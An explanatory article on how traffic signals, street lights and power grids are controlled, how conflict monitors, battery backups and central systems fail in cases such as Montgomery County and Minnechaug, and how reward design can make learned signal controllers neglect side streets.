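# Failures of automated traffic signals, street lighting and power grids, and how people adapt to them

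## How are traffic signals, street lights and power grids controlled, and what does AI decide?

Traffic signals, street lights and power grids are under automatic control nearly all the time. A computer in a roadside cabinet changes the lights at an intersection. A light sensor or a clock switches on the street lights at dusk. On the grid, control-room software, human operators and fast local devices keep electricity supply matched to demand. Traffic signals and street lights draw power from the grid, so a grid fault can shut off both.

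In recent years some cities have added artificial intelligence (AI) to this equipment, mostly machine learning, which is software whose rules come from training on data instead of from a programmer. How much this software decides varies widely between cities, and can't be reliably judged from the word "AI" in a press release.

### One intersection, from detector to lamp

When a car pulls up to a red light on a side street, a detector registers it and sends an input to the signal controller, the computer in the roadside cabinet that controls when each light changes. The detector may be a wire loop under the asphalt, a camera or a radar unit. The controller records a "call", or request for green. When the side street's turn comes, the controller switches the lamps through an intermediate part because they need a higher voltage than it runs on. In the US equipment covered by the National Academies'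 *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), this part is a load switch, which turns the controller's 12- or 24-volt direct current output into 120-volt alternating current at the signal head. A separate device, the conflict monitor, checks for unsafe combinations such as green in two crossing directions.

The controller's basic unit is the phase, a set of movements at the intersection that get a green light together. A yellow light follows each phase, then usually a second or two of red in all directions, so that the last cars can clear. A cycle is one complete sequence of phases. A simple 90-second cycle might give the main road 50 seconds of green and the side street 30, with two changeovers of 5 seconds each.

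Engineers often coordinate neighbouring signals along a main road so that a group of cars meets one green after another. They give the signals the same cycle length and delay each green by a set time, called an offset, which every controller measures against a shared master clock. If two signals are 1,320 feet apart and traffic moves at 30 miles per hour, or 44 feet per second, the second green should begin about 30 seconds after the first.

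### Four kinds of timing

Under a fixed plan, a signal runs on preset timings regardless of traffic. Engineers count vehicles, calculate the cycle and green times, and store several plans, and a clock selects the morning, midday or evening plan. The US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by the National Academies' manual, notes that a signal without detectors is immune to detector failure. But it cannot respond to an unexpected surge in traffic, and an agency might revisit the plans only every three to five years.

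Vehicle-actuated control makes its decisions from second to second. The controller decides whether to end the current green and which phase to serve next, and it can skip a phase that nobody has called. Three settings govern most of this:

- The minimum green is the shortest green the controller may show. FHWA gives 7 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour or less.
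- The passage time is the longest gap between cars that the controller will tolerate. If no car crosses the detector before this timer runs out, the green ends.
- The maximum green ends the phase even if cars keep coming, provided that someone is waiting elsewhere. It also limits the damage from a broken detector that reports a car continuously.

Fixed and actuated control often run on the same equipment. Manufacturers design modern controllers for actuated operation, but an engineer can get fixed timing by setting the maximum green to the desired length and placing a permanent call on every phase. An intersection can therefore switch from actuated to fixed control without new hardware.

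Adaptive control continuously adjusts signal timing to measured traffic, with or without machine learning. FHWA describes adaptive systems that forecast traffic a short time ahead and then change the length and even the order of phases, to the point where cycle and offset lose their usual meaning. These systems need many sensors, ideally two per lane on each stretch of road. Traffic-responsive control, a simpler method, takes between one cycle and 15 minutes to react to a change in demand. Neither method is common. Aleksandar Stevanovic, a traffic engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, estimated in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that only 4 to 5 percent of US signals work in adaptive mode.

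A learned controller gets its decision rule from training on data or in simulation. Engineers define a score, such as total waiting time, and training finds a rule that does well on it. The controller may choose the length of the next green light, or decide every few seconds whether to hold the current phase or move to the next.

Most published results for learned controllers come from simulation, and they depend heavily on which type of control is used for comparison. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3 percent less delay than fixed timing at one simulated intersection, but 34.4 percent less than actuated control. Those figures imply that actuated control, which relies on ordinary detectors, had already cut delay by about 18 percent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*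 (2026) uses a harder comparison, actuated control with optimised settings, and reports gains of 11 to 31 percent depending on the traffic movement. For a simulated stretch of Sheppard Avenue in Toronto, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports up to 19 percent less total time spent than under the city's existing plan.

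### Street lights

The simplest street light has its own light sensor, which closes a switch at dusk and opens it at dawn. A clock in a street cabinet controls other lamps, calculating sunset from the date and location. Either way, the controller switches the lamp about twice a day.

Newer installations put a networked controller on each lamp. The controller switches and dims the lamp, measures its power use, and reports to a central server, where staff can change the schedule for a whole district. The controller usually stores its schedule, so the lamp still comes on if the link to the server drops. AI has little to decide here because a timetable or a simple motion-sensor rule is enough.

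### The power grid

A power grid is harder to control because its wires store no electricity, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. The frequency of the alternating current (60 cycles per second in North America, 50 in Europe) shows how closely they match. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls.

Power grids have several layers of control that act at different speeds. Governors raise or lower each generator's output within seconds. Central software sends generators new output targets every few seconds, while operators and market software schedule generation from minutes to a day ahead. Voltage varies from place to place, so generators, transformers and capacitor banks correct it locally.

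Operators in a control room watch measurements from substations, and their software repeatedly calculates whether the grid would survive the loss of any one line or power station. If supply runs short, they can order load shedding, deliberate and usually rotating power cuts that keep demand within supply. A relay that detects a short circuit on a line opens a breaker in around a tenth of a second without an operator's command, using settings that engineers calculated in advance.

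In power grids, machine learning is most established in forecasting electricity demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Operators and conventional optimisation software act on these forecasts, so a bad forecast can lead to a bad schedule even though the AI does not switch any equipment itself.

### What AI does in deployed signal systems

The most limited use of AI in traffic control is to analyze camera images. Việt Nam News' *Hà Nội turns to AI and data to tackle traffic congestion* describes this use in Hanoi, where traffic police manage signals at 564 intersections. Software connected to the cameras helps officers spot queues and violations, and the officers then adjust the signals, reroute vehicles or send someone to the scene.

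Google's Project Green Light proposes changes to signal timings. It uses anonymised movement data from phones to infer an intersection's current timing from how cars stop and start, then suggests small changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, explains in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the system has no direct connection to the city's signal controls. Engineers review each proposal on a dashboard and decide whether to enter it. If Google's system broke down, Boston's signals would keep running on their existing plan.

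Engineers have to review the software's suggestions because it sometimes gets the phases wrong at complicated intersections and leaves out some of the city's priorities. Boston's standards, for example, require at least 20 seconds of crossing time at a 45-foot crosswalk, however heavy the traffic is. Scientific American reported that engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored Green Light's suggestions because they had deliberately set the lights to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets.

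Other systems set green times directly. West Allis, Wisconsin, a city next to Milwaukee, announced in September 2026 that it had installed a NoTraffic platform at twelve intersections to cope with traffic from a freeway reconstruction. Video and radar units track vehicles, and the platform changes the timings in real time. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that, since August 2025, a controller at one busy intersection north of San Francisco has run traffic simulations up to ten times a second and picked the best timing from a set of allowable plans.

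Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes software that diagnoses congestion, generates a new timing plan and sends it to the signals at 62 intersections in Beijing's Chaoyang district. The software completes a round of automatic checks every 15 to 20 minutes. Traffic police used to do this work by going through reports one intersection at a time.

It is unclear whether the systems in San Anselmo, West Allis or Chaoyang use machine learning to choose signal timings. Machine learning may well detect the traffic while a conventional search through possible timings selects one. The description of San Anselmo's system suggests this, and the public accounts of the other two don't settle the question either. An agency buying such a system would want to know, because detection and timing selection can fail separately.

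The reported benefits look alike at first sight, but the evidence behind them differs.

| Place | Role of the software | Reported effect | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Proposes timings to engineers | 13.5% less delay on average in the pilot's second phase | The analytics firm INRIX, in partnership with the City of Boston |
| West Allis | Sets timings at 12 intersections | 25.2% less delay over the day | City of West Allis; no outside evaluator named |
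| San Anselmo | Sets timings at 1 intersection | About 30% less time spent in traffic | Not stated by the U.S. Department of Transportation |
| Chaoyang, Beijing | Issues plans to 62 intersections | At least 15% less delay on average at main intersections | Unnamed monitoring, in Beijing Daily |

Boston's figure, from the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, deserves the most trust. Although the city chose the evaluator, the evaluator was neither Google nor the department that changed the lights. Franklin-Hodge also acknowledges that Boston reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because they had brought no improvement or had made things worse. Google's headline figure of up to 30 percent fewer stops is a preliminary maximum.

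There is more reason for caution about the West Allis numbers. The platform produces its own before-and-after measurements, and the city does not say whether its published results rely on them. Freeway construction was also changing traffic at the time. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer who is developing a similar tool, made the general point to Scientific American that "it's all dependent on the baseline you're comparing to." The city also claims $25.5 million of benefits over five years and a benefit-cost ratio of 71 to 1. Those figures imply a cost of about $360,000, less than half of the roughly $770,000 in state funding that the city reports for the project. These problems do not show that the system fails to help.

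AI still directly controls only a small number of intersections in these cities, while its advisory use has spread faster. Boston has applied Green Light's proposals at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised intersections, and the programme had reached 18 cities by the time of the mayor's announcement. Vancouver began a free pilot in July 2026, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. An official in Dubai told a radio programme that the emirate would connect all its signals to one centre by early 2027 and let AI adjust the timings, according to Khaleej Times' *AI-powered traffic lights in Dubai expected to cut congestion* (2026). He said congestion was expected to fall by 10 percent.

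### Four categories of failure

Loss of function, when equipment stops working, is the most obvious kind of failure. A common example is a traffic signal that goes dark in a power cut. Every driver who reaches it can see that something is wrong.

Equipment is stuck when it still runs but no longer responds to changing conditions. For example, a street lamp may stay on at noon because its light sensor has failed, or a signal may hold red on one road indefinitely. People notice this too, though drivers may need a few minutes at a red light to be sure.

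A silent failure is harder to catch because the system seems to run normally while making bad decisions. For example, a broken detector on an empty side street might report a waiting car all day, so the controller gives that street its maximum green in every cycle. The lights still change in the proper order, so the conflict monitor finds nothing unsafe, and drivers on the main road wait longer than they should without knowing why. Boston had similar faults. Franklin-Hodge writes that some of the improvements Green Light identified turned out to stem from broken detectors or misconfigured signal plans, which suggests that the city had not known about them.

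In a common-cause failure, many units fail at once because they share a supply, network, clock, software or model. When a storm brings down one power line, a dozen signals and all the street lamps between them may go out together, and a repair crew that could easily have handled one dark intersection has twelve to deal with. A common-cause failure can also be silent. If a technician loads the wrong time into a master clock, every signal on the road will run the wrong plan for the hour, but each will seem to be working when looked at alone.

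## What happens when a signal or lighting system malfunctions?

A traffic signal's most dangerous fault is showing green to two crossing roads at once. Engineers rely on a device called a conflict monitor to detect this and switch the intersection to flashing operation. The monitor can't correct bad timing, and a signal without a battery still goes dark in a power cut. Lighting systems don't need a conflict monitor because no combination of lit lamps is dangerous. When their controls fail, the lights usually stay on.

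### How the conflict monitor works

Agencies use several names for this device. Washington State's transportation department treats "conflict monitor" and "malfunction management unit" as synonyms in its test procedure (WSDOT, 2024).

The monitor divides the intersection into channels, roughly one for each set of lamps that change together. A circuit card in the monitor sets which channels may show green at the same time. The North Carolina Department of Transportation's standard drawing, *2018 Conflict Monitor Programming*, covers a monitor with 18 channels, which make 153 possible pairs. The card comes with a diode, a small electronic part, for every pair. Each diode forbids its two channels from showing green together, and a technician removes it to permit that combination.

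Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014), in *Green Lights Forever*, describe a Michigan board that instead uses a wire jumper to connect each permitted pair. A blank card of either type permits nothing. However, losing a diode in North Carolina would permit a pair that should be forbidden, whereas losing a jumper in Michigan would forbid a safe pair and unnecessarily send the intersection into flash, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

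The monitor measures voltage at the terminals where the wires leave the cabinet for the lamps, so it can catch faults that occur after the controller has sent the correct command. If a load switch sticks, for example, the green lamp may still have power after the controller has switched to red. EDI's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, a US manufacturer's manual, describes a monitor that checks for conflicts among green, yellow and walk signals. This monitor also registers a fault if a channel has no voltage on any of its lamps for more than one second, because drivers on that approach would see no signal. But it doesn't measure light, so a burned-out lamp that still has power can pass the check.

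Lamps don't all switch at exactly the same time, so the monitor has to tolerate very brief overlaps. According to EDI's *NSM-3E NEMA TS-1 Enhanced Signal Monitor Operations Manual* (2017), the monitor ignores conflicts shorter than 200 milliseconds and must treat any longer than 450 milliseconds as a fault. It typically trips at 350 milliseconds, about the time a car at 30 miles per hour takes to travel 15 feet.

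With this tolerance alone, the monitor could miss a flickering green light that a driver could easily see. A faulty load switch might light the green for 100 milliseconds, turn it off, and light it again a moment later, so no single flicker would last long enough to trip the monitor. EDI's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* describes an additional check that combines repeated pulses into one event and trips the monitor if they go on for too long.

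When the monitor finds a fault, it cuts the current to a relay, which switches the lamps from the controller to flashing operation. Because the relay needs current to keep the lamps in normal operation, the signal also flashes if the monitor loses its own power.

### An example with two roads and a crossing

Suppose a main road crosses a side road, and the only pedestrian crossing is over the main road. Pedestrians walk while the side road has a green light. The monitor needs three channels, so its card must specify whether each of the three pairs of channels may be active at the same time.

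| Pair | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main road green, side road green | No | The vehicles' paths cross |
| Main road green, walk signal | No | People would be walking in front of through traffic |
| Side road green, walk signal | Yes | Side-road traffic runs alongside the crossing, and turning drivers must give way |

In one possible failure, a side road has had a green light for ten seconds and several people are crossing the main road when the load switch for the main road's green fails and sends power to the lamp. The controller is still ordering red for the main road, so its commands contain no error. But the terminals for the main road's green, the side road's green and the walk signal now all carry voltage, and the main road's green must not be on at the same time as either of the other two.

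The monitor does nothing for the first fifth of a second. After about a third of a second it trips, the relay releases, and the signals on both roads flash red. Some main-road drivers may glimpse a green light, but few would have time to act on it.

If the same load switch had stuck during the main road's green, there would have been no conflict at first. The monitor would have tripped later, at the latest when the controller switched the side road to green.

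### What the monitor misses

The monitor can't detect a silent failure such as the broken detector described earlier, because the lamps never show a forbidden pair. It also wouldn't trip if the controller held the main road on red for an hour.

Ghena and colleagues found that when someone had compromised the controller, the monitor still prevented too-short yellows and conflicting greens, but it didn't prevent legal combinations with harmful timing. Nor does it prevent harmful timing from any other source, such as an engineer's typing error or a learned controller, so someone has to notice when bad timing stops traffic.

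The protection also depends on the card. If a technician mistakenly sets it to allow the main road and the side road to have green together, the monitor will accept the crossing greens as normal. North Dakota's test form, NDDOT's *Traffic Signal Malfunction Management Unit Test* (2023), guards against this by listing the yellow and green of each phase, and each crosswalk, with a space for the terminals that conflict with it. WSDOT tests monitors with simulated conflicts and supply failures, but its staff first swap the intersection's own card for a laboratory one, so a pass shows that the monitor works but not that the card is right for that intersection.

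Testing on the street is awkward because the technician has to cause faults while people are using the road. The City of Toronto (2017) requires a police officer to direct traffic during its field test and tells technicians to warn the officer that the signals will be inconsistent. Technicians also check each load switch while it is off and replace it if more than 3 volts leak through.

### Flashing red and the reset

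A driver who meets a flashing red light must stop, as at a stop sign, and may proceed when the way is clear. When every approach flashes red, the intersection works as an all-way stop. On a busy road this is much slower than a working signal, but it avoids giving a green light to conflicting streams of traffic at the same time.

The Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) wants signals to flash only red, in every direction, after a fault. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* explains that drivers act on experience, and mixing flash types can confuse people who are used to all-red. A driver at a flashing red might expect the cross traffic to stop too, and pull out in front of a car that has a flashing yellow. TxDOT does allow yellow-red flash for other purposes, such as maintenance or quiet hours at night.

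Other places also accept yellow-red after a fault. Toronto's procedure allows either pattern, and the Michigan intersection in the study by Ghena and colleagues switches to flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road. This keeps the heavier traffic moving, but side-road drivers have to judge a gap in it.

A conflict fault remains until the monitor receives a reset command. EDI's monitor stores the fault in permanent memory, so the signal resumes flashing when power returns after an outage. Otherwise, a short power cut could return the signal to normal operation while its load switch was still stuck.

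The City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Flash Reset Procedure* (2012) describes how to reset a signal after a conflict flash. The technician first confirms the flash with the dispatcher and records the point the controller had reached in its cycle, the lights on the load switches, and the monitor's fault messages and active channels. The cabinet's documents show which lamps belong to those channels. The technician then traces and repairs the fault, logs the repair and records the supply voltages.

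The technician resets the monitor only after this, while the controller is under hand control and the lamps are still flashing. The technician then steps the controller to the main road's yellow and turns the flash off at a suitable moment in the traffic. Drivers see five seconds of yellow, then red in all directions. Once everyone has stopped, the technician returns the controller to automatic operation, and the next phase turns green. If the signal went straight from flashing red to green, a driver from the other road could still be halfway across.

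### Denver's two accounts

In July 2026, Denver resident Jill Gallegos described the failure that conflict monitors are meant to prevent. She regularly uses the intersection of Santa Fe Drive and Mississippi Avenue, one of the city's busiest, and told the television station Denver7 that on July 25 the signal there appeared to be red on all sides and then turned green on all sides. She said this happened on several days that week, and that she had called 311, the city's general service line, to warn that there would be an accident. Comments in a neighbourhood Facebook group suggested that the problem continued after that.

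A spokesperson for Denver's Department of Transportation and Infrastructure said that the signal controller's log showed a potential voltage issue on July 27. The department said that it had "not seen or heard of any issue since" and that the signal was working correctly.

These accounts differ in date and fault, so the log entry neither confirms nor refutes what Gallegos saw. Green lights on all sides would normally last long enough for a passer-by to notice only if there were two faults, one that lit the lamps and another, such as a wrongly configured card, that kept the monitor from acting. A voltage problem could be much more ordinary. Denver may use different equipment, but on the monitor described in EDI's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, a fault in the cabinet's 24-volt supply makes the signal flash until the voltage recovers, and no technician has to visit.

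The monitor's fault record would be more useful evidence than the controller's log, since the monitor measures what reaches the lamps. In its statement to Denver7, the department mentioned only the controller. It also asked residents to report malfunctions to the police non-emergency number instead of 311, because the response is faster.

### How long do signal batteries last?

Conflict monitors and flashing red signals both need electricity, so an intersection without a backup supply goes dark in a power cut. Drivers then have to work out who goes first, as a later section describes.

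Battery backup became practical when cities replaced incandescent bulbs with LEDs. According to TxDOT's *Uninterruptible Power Supply/Battery Back-up (UPS/BBU) System*, an LED signal lamp uses about 20 watts or less, compared with 150 watts for the older bulb. Most LED intersections in Texas need 400 to 600 watts, and four 12-volt batteries can run an intersection's signals for up to four to six hours. Electronics in the cabinet detect the loss of mains power and switch to the batteries automatically.

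How long a backup battery lasts depends on the load, so advertised hours mean little unless the load is given. The Boston Transportation Department's *Specification for Battery Backup System* (2023) requires 2.5 hours at 1,500 watts, or 3.75 kilowatt-hours. That is less time than the Texas figures but more energy, since those work out at about 2.4 kilowatt-hours. At a 500-watt intersection, Boston's minimum battery would last around seven and a half hours. It has to meet the specification at 77 degrees Fahrenheit, and an old or cold battery would run for less time. Boston also forbids contractors to connect the battery to street lighting circuits, so a signal there may keep working while the street lamps are dark.

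Many agencies make the battery last longer by switching signals to flash before it runs out. In Irving, Texas, signals run normally for six to eight hours and then flash for four more, according to Irving Weekly's *Traffic Signal Battery Backup Program Keeps Drivers And Emergency Services Safe*. In *Development of Low Voltage/Extended Runtime Signalized Intersection Using Backup Power*, Lin, Kourtellis and colleagues (2021) estimated that a large intersection in Tampa, Florida, needs about 300 watts in full operation and 188 watts in flash, so the same charge lasts roughly 60 percent longer in flash.

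Only some traffic signals have backup batteries. In Kingston, Ontario, technicians have fitted them at 71 of 200 signalised intersections, according to Utilities Kingston's *Emergency Power at Traffic Signals*. TxDOT lets its districts decide which signals get batteries and suggests priorities, including roads with more than 20,000 vehicles a day, intersections near fire stations, and places that a repair crew can't reach within 30 minutes. But for signals linked to a railway crossing, TxDOT's *Uninterruptible Power Supply/Battery Back-up System* requires at least four hours of full operation before the signal may drop to flashing red.

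Batteries suit short, local power cuts. In a long regional cut, intersections with similar batteries lose grid power together, and their batteries run out within a few hours of each other, just when an agency's crews are busiest. Demand for battery power is also uneven. Irving recorded a combined 1,249 minutes of signals running on batteries one January and 109,000 minutes, or about 1,800 hours, the next month.

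Most of Florida's traffic signals survive a hurricane's wind but then have no electricity, so the state has looked for backup power that would outlast the storm. Lin and colleagues aimed for five days of backup but cut this to three because of the cost. Running their Tampa intersection fully for five days would take 36 kilowatt-hours, about fifteen times what the Texas batteries deliver. They say Florida's standard lead-acid batteries last eight hours at most. In their tests, a lithium battery ran an intersection for 20 hours, while a smaller battery with solar panels kept going for several days. The panels recharged the smaller battery by day, and it ran the signal for an average of 14 hours overnight, but this setup depends on sunny weather after the storm. A propane generator worked for as long as it had fuel, but a car could hit the tank.

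### When the central computer fails

Signals can also disrupt traffic across a whole county even when they have power and obey their conflict monitors. This happened in Montgomery County, Maryland, just outside Washington, D.C., where a central computer dating from around 1980 switched the county's 750 or so signals from one timing plan to another. The computer crashed shortly before midnight on November 3, 2009, and after a restart it crashed again by 3 a.m., according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009).

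The traffic lights stayed on but never received the command to start the morning rush-hour plan, due between 7 and 7:30, so they kept to their ordinary off-peak timing (The Washington Times, 2009). Main roads didn't get the long, coordinated greens that commuters relied on. A spokesman for the motoring club AAA called the result "absolute gridlock and chaos". County officials maintained that safety was not at issue because no lights had gone out.

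This was a silent common-cause failure. Each signal was showing a legal sequence, so none of the 750 conflict monitors could have detected it.

County crews adjusted about 200 signals by hand and used reports from a traffic plane and bus drivers to find the worst jams. Engineers tracked down a retired contractor who knew the old system and talked through their diagnosis with him. The county made its buses free on Thursday and Friday, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic signals fixed after two painful days* (2009). The central connection returned about 6 p.m. on Thursday, November 5, and the last signals rejoined it around 11.

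Afterwards, the county put backup equipment at 200 intersections to keep the signals on time without the central computer, and planned to do the same at 200 more. A controller with its own clock and a stored timetable can start the rush-hour plan by itself. Officials did not investigate why the old part had failed, because they were already going to replace the system. Montgomery County's *Traffic Signal System Modernization* (2014) confirms nearly two days of significant congestion and says the failure led the county to speed up the replacement.

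The system failed again on June 29, 2010, before the county had replaced the computer. A leaking air conditioner apparently cut the computer's power, and signals at about 750 intersections fell out of step, according to NBC Washington's *Air Conditioner the Culprit in Traffic Signal Meltdown* (2010). This time the signals were back to normal by 10 a.m. The county replaced the computer with a $25 million system in 2012, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Montgomery County traffic system replaces room-size computer* (2012).

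Another fault in June 2026 had a much milder effect. A broken fibre-optic cable cut off the live view of about 450 signals in the southern half of the county. The signals kept to their schedules, but the county no longer received automatic reports when one went out. With thunderstorms in the forecast, it asked residents to phone in any outages, according to Montgomery County's *Montgomery Update* (2026). Drivers could replace the automatic reports because anyone can recognise a dark signal, but they would have been much less help in finding signals with the wrong timing plan.

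New York City lost a communications network in April 2019 because the week count in Global Positioning System (GPS) signals returned to zero. GPS satellites transmit the date as a week number, and the older signal format has room for only 1,024 values, so the count resets about every 20 years. When it reset on April 6, receivers with outdated software could no longer work out the correct date.

The city's own wireless network, NYCWiN, used GPS time to synchronize its radio sites. According to Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), a review the city commissioned, the sites lost their connection to the satellites but kept working for a while on stored time. As the stored time expired, they drifted out of sync and dropped off the network one by one during the night. The city did not fully restore the network until April 17.

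Gartner concluded that a timely software update would have prevented the failure. The Department of Homeland Security had warned of the date change a year earlier, and the update was commercially available. But the contractor would have had to visit every site to install it, and nobody told the city about this option. New York was already planning to shut the network down, which Gartner considered part of the explanation.

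The effect on traffic is easy to exaggerate. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the glitch had disrupted traffic lights at 13,000 intersections, but also that Mayor Bill de Blasio saw no serious impact. StateScoop's *NYC works to reboot wireless network after GPS update crashed it* more specifically lists the transport department's traffic-light programming among the functions that went offline. Signals can keep working when the city loses the ability to send them new timings. The mayor's remark would make sense if the controllers kept running their existing timing plans, but none of these accounts describes the signals' behaviour in detail.

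### When lighting controls fail

The lights at Minnechaug Regional High School in Wilbraham, Massachusetts, also depended on a central computer. The school opened in 2012 with a highly automated lighting system to save energy. In August 2021 the server that controlled it failed, and nearly 7,000 indoor lights stayed on day and night. They were still on about 17 months later, in January 2023, when the story reached national television.

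The school's lighting system had no manual override. Staff could unscrew bulbs or flip circuit breakers, but flipping a breaker left an entire section of the building dark, according to WBUR's *There is a light that never goes out in a Wilbraham school*. The company that had installed the system had changed hands several times, and supply-chain delays held up the parts. The district first thought it would have to replace the whole system for $1.2 million, but later found that new lighting panels, a new server and updated software would cost $75,000 to $80,000.

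Accounts of the cause differ. WBUR describes a computer glitch and a failed server, while *Lighting snafu at high school has cost Massachusetts district at least $100,000* (Kennedy, 2023) relays a Springfield Republican report that malware had corrupted the server. In either case, the lights behaved as intended. The superintendent explained that the system was designed to default to "on" if anything went wrong, particularly with emergencies such as fires in mind.

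Leaving the lights on when the system fails is a sensible default for a school, because people who have to leave in a hurry need to see the stairs. A light left on over a weekend hurts nobody, but it wastes electricity, which Kennedy says cost an extra $2,000 to $5,000 a month. The automated system had saved about $2,000 a month for ten years, or some $240,000, so this failure used up at least two-fifths of those savings.

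Bellingham, Washington, had a similar fault outdoors. Starting in late 2015, the city converted its 3,900 street lights to LEDs within a year. It also added a networked control system to save more by dimming the lights when full brightness wasn't needed. The lights did not dim at the programmed times or switch off during the day, according to the City of Bellingham. The contractor could not fix these problems.

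It is safer for street lights to stay on by default when they malfunction, because a dark street at night can put people at risk, while a lamp lit during the day wastes power. A lamp that never switches off uses about twice as much electricity over a year as one that runs from dusk to dawn. The fault can also go unreported for longer than if the lamp had gone dark, because residents have less reason to complain about a lit lamp.

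The school and the city chose different repairs. Minnechaug kept central control and added a manual override so that staff could turn the lights off if the server failed again. Bellingham's council removed its control system and had a light sensor fitted to every lamp, so a broken sensor now affects only the lamp it controls. The new lights can't dim, so the city gave up the extra savings it had hoped to get from dimming. But it kept most of the benefit, because power consumption for street lighting had fallen by nearly 40 percent since the LED conversion, even though the dimming never worked as planned.

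## How can a controller that learns from data fail?

A learned controller can make drivers wait needlessly even when all its equipment works. Its training may have rewarded the wrong thing, traffic may have changed since then, or real traffic may differ from the simulator used for training. A dead sensor can also corrupt its input, and its mistakes can spread to the next intersection. The conflict monitor still guards against giving crossing traffic green lights at the same time, so the usual result is bad timing, a silent failure. Almost all the evidence on these failures comes from simulation.

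### How training works

Most learned signal controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score after each one, and gradually adjusts its decision rule to score higher. An engineer has to specify the state (what the controller can measure), the available actions, and the reward (the score).

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, a simulation study led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, the state is the number of cars in each lane and how long each current green has lasted. The action is the choice of the next pair of compatible phases from eight possible pairs. The reward is the total delay of all cars approaching the intersection, divided by 300 seconds and made negative. Ten cars with 30 seconds of delay each therefore give a reward of −1.

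Training looks for the rule with the largest discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one decision later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Georgia Tech team set it at 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions ahead counts for 37 percent as much as the same reward now. With a factor of 0.95 and a decision every ten seconds, a reward five minutes ahead would count for only about a fifth as much. A rule that brings a small gain now can then score well even if it causes a jam ten minutes later.

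The controller's choices are close to random at first, so researchers train it in a simulator. Each Georgia Tech controller was trained on 5,000 simulated hours of traffic, or about seven months.

### A reward that ignores the side street

Suppose a main road is saturated, so that one car crosses the stop line every 2 seconds while the light is green, and a single car is waiting on the side street. Letting that car through requires a 6-second green and two 5-second changeovers, which takes 16 seconds away from the main road. Eight fewer cars leave the main road so that one can leave the side street.

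If the reward is the number of departures, serving that car lowers the reward by seven points, so the controller will never do it while the main road stays saturated.

A longer queue on the side street doesn't help. Suppose n cars are waiting there, where n is at least three, and they also leave at one every 2 seconds. Serving them takes 10 seconds for the changeovers plus 2n seconds for the cars. The main road loses 5 + n departures in that time and the side street gains n, so the total falls by five however many cars are waiting.

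*Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) defines a throughput reward that counts the vehicles and pedestrians cleared since the last action. In the simulations of *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020), throughput was consistently the worst reward tested. Cars waited an average of 28 seconds in light traffic and 56 in heavy traffic, compared with 6 and 21 seconds under a simple rule that serves the longest queue. Saturation can't explain the result in light traffic, so the reward must have caused other problems as well. However, *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) reports that throughput rewards made learning more stable, with less variation between training runs.

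The simplest penalty for waiting, a reward equal to minus the number of cars waiting at each moment, doesn't fix the problem. Serving the side street removes one car from the count but leaves eight more on the main road, so the controller still doesn't serve it. Over an unlimited horizon, this reward and the original one favour exactly the same rule, because the number waiting is always arrivals minus departures and the signal doesn't affect arrivals.

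The Georgia Tech controller, which minimises total delay, showed a mild form of this. When the researchers tested it on unfamiliar traffic, two left turns with 60 cars an hour had slightly more delay than under ordinary actuated control. The researchers suggest that a reward based on total delay may give less priority to movements with very little traffic.

One repair is to give a car more weight the longer it has waited. The basic reward in *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) is the fall in the total waiting time of all cars at the intersection. When a car leaves, its whole wait drops out of the total. If each main-road car has waited 20 seconds, releasing eight of them removes 160 seconds, so releasing the side-street car earns more once it has waited longer than about 160 seconds. The full reward adds terms for fairness and coordination. But in the 2020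 tests where throughput ranked last, rewards based on changes in waiting time were also among the worst performers, so a reward that gets the side-street car served can still train a poor controller.

Another repair keeps the departures reward and subtracts a penalty for long waits. The penalty has to be large enough, because discounting limits its total. Suppose the controller decides every second with γ = 0.99 and loses p points for each second a call goes unanswered beyond the first minute. A penalty that continues forever then has a discounted total of p(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 100p. Serving the side street reduces the reward by about seven points, so the driver waits forever if p = 0.05, which makes the total penalty five points, but gets a green if p = 0.1, which makes it ten.

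Penalties of this kind are common. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) penalises unequal service between two conflicting traffic flows. Giving that penalty more weight makes the service more even but reduces the total number of cars that get through. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers signals that control the rate at which cars enter a motorway. It applies a heavy penalty once the queue fills 90 percent of the ramp, which discourages an overflow but doesn't guarantee to prevent one.

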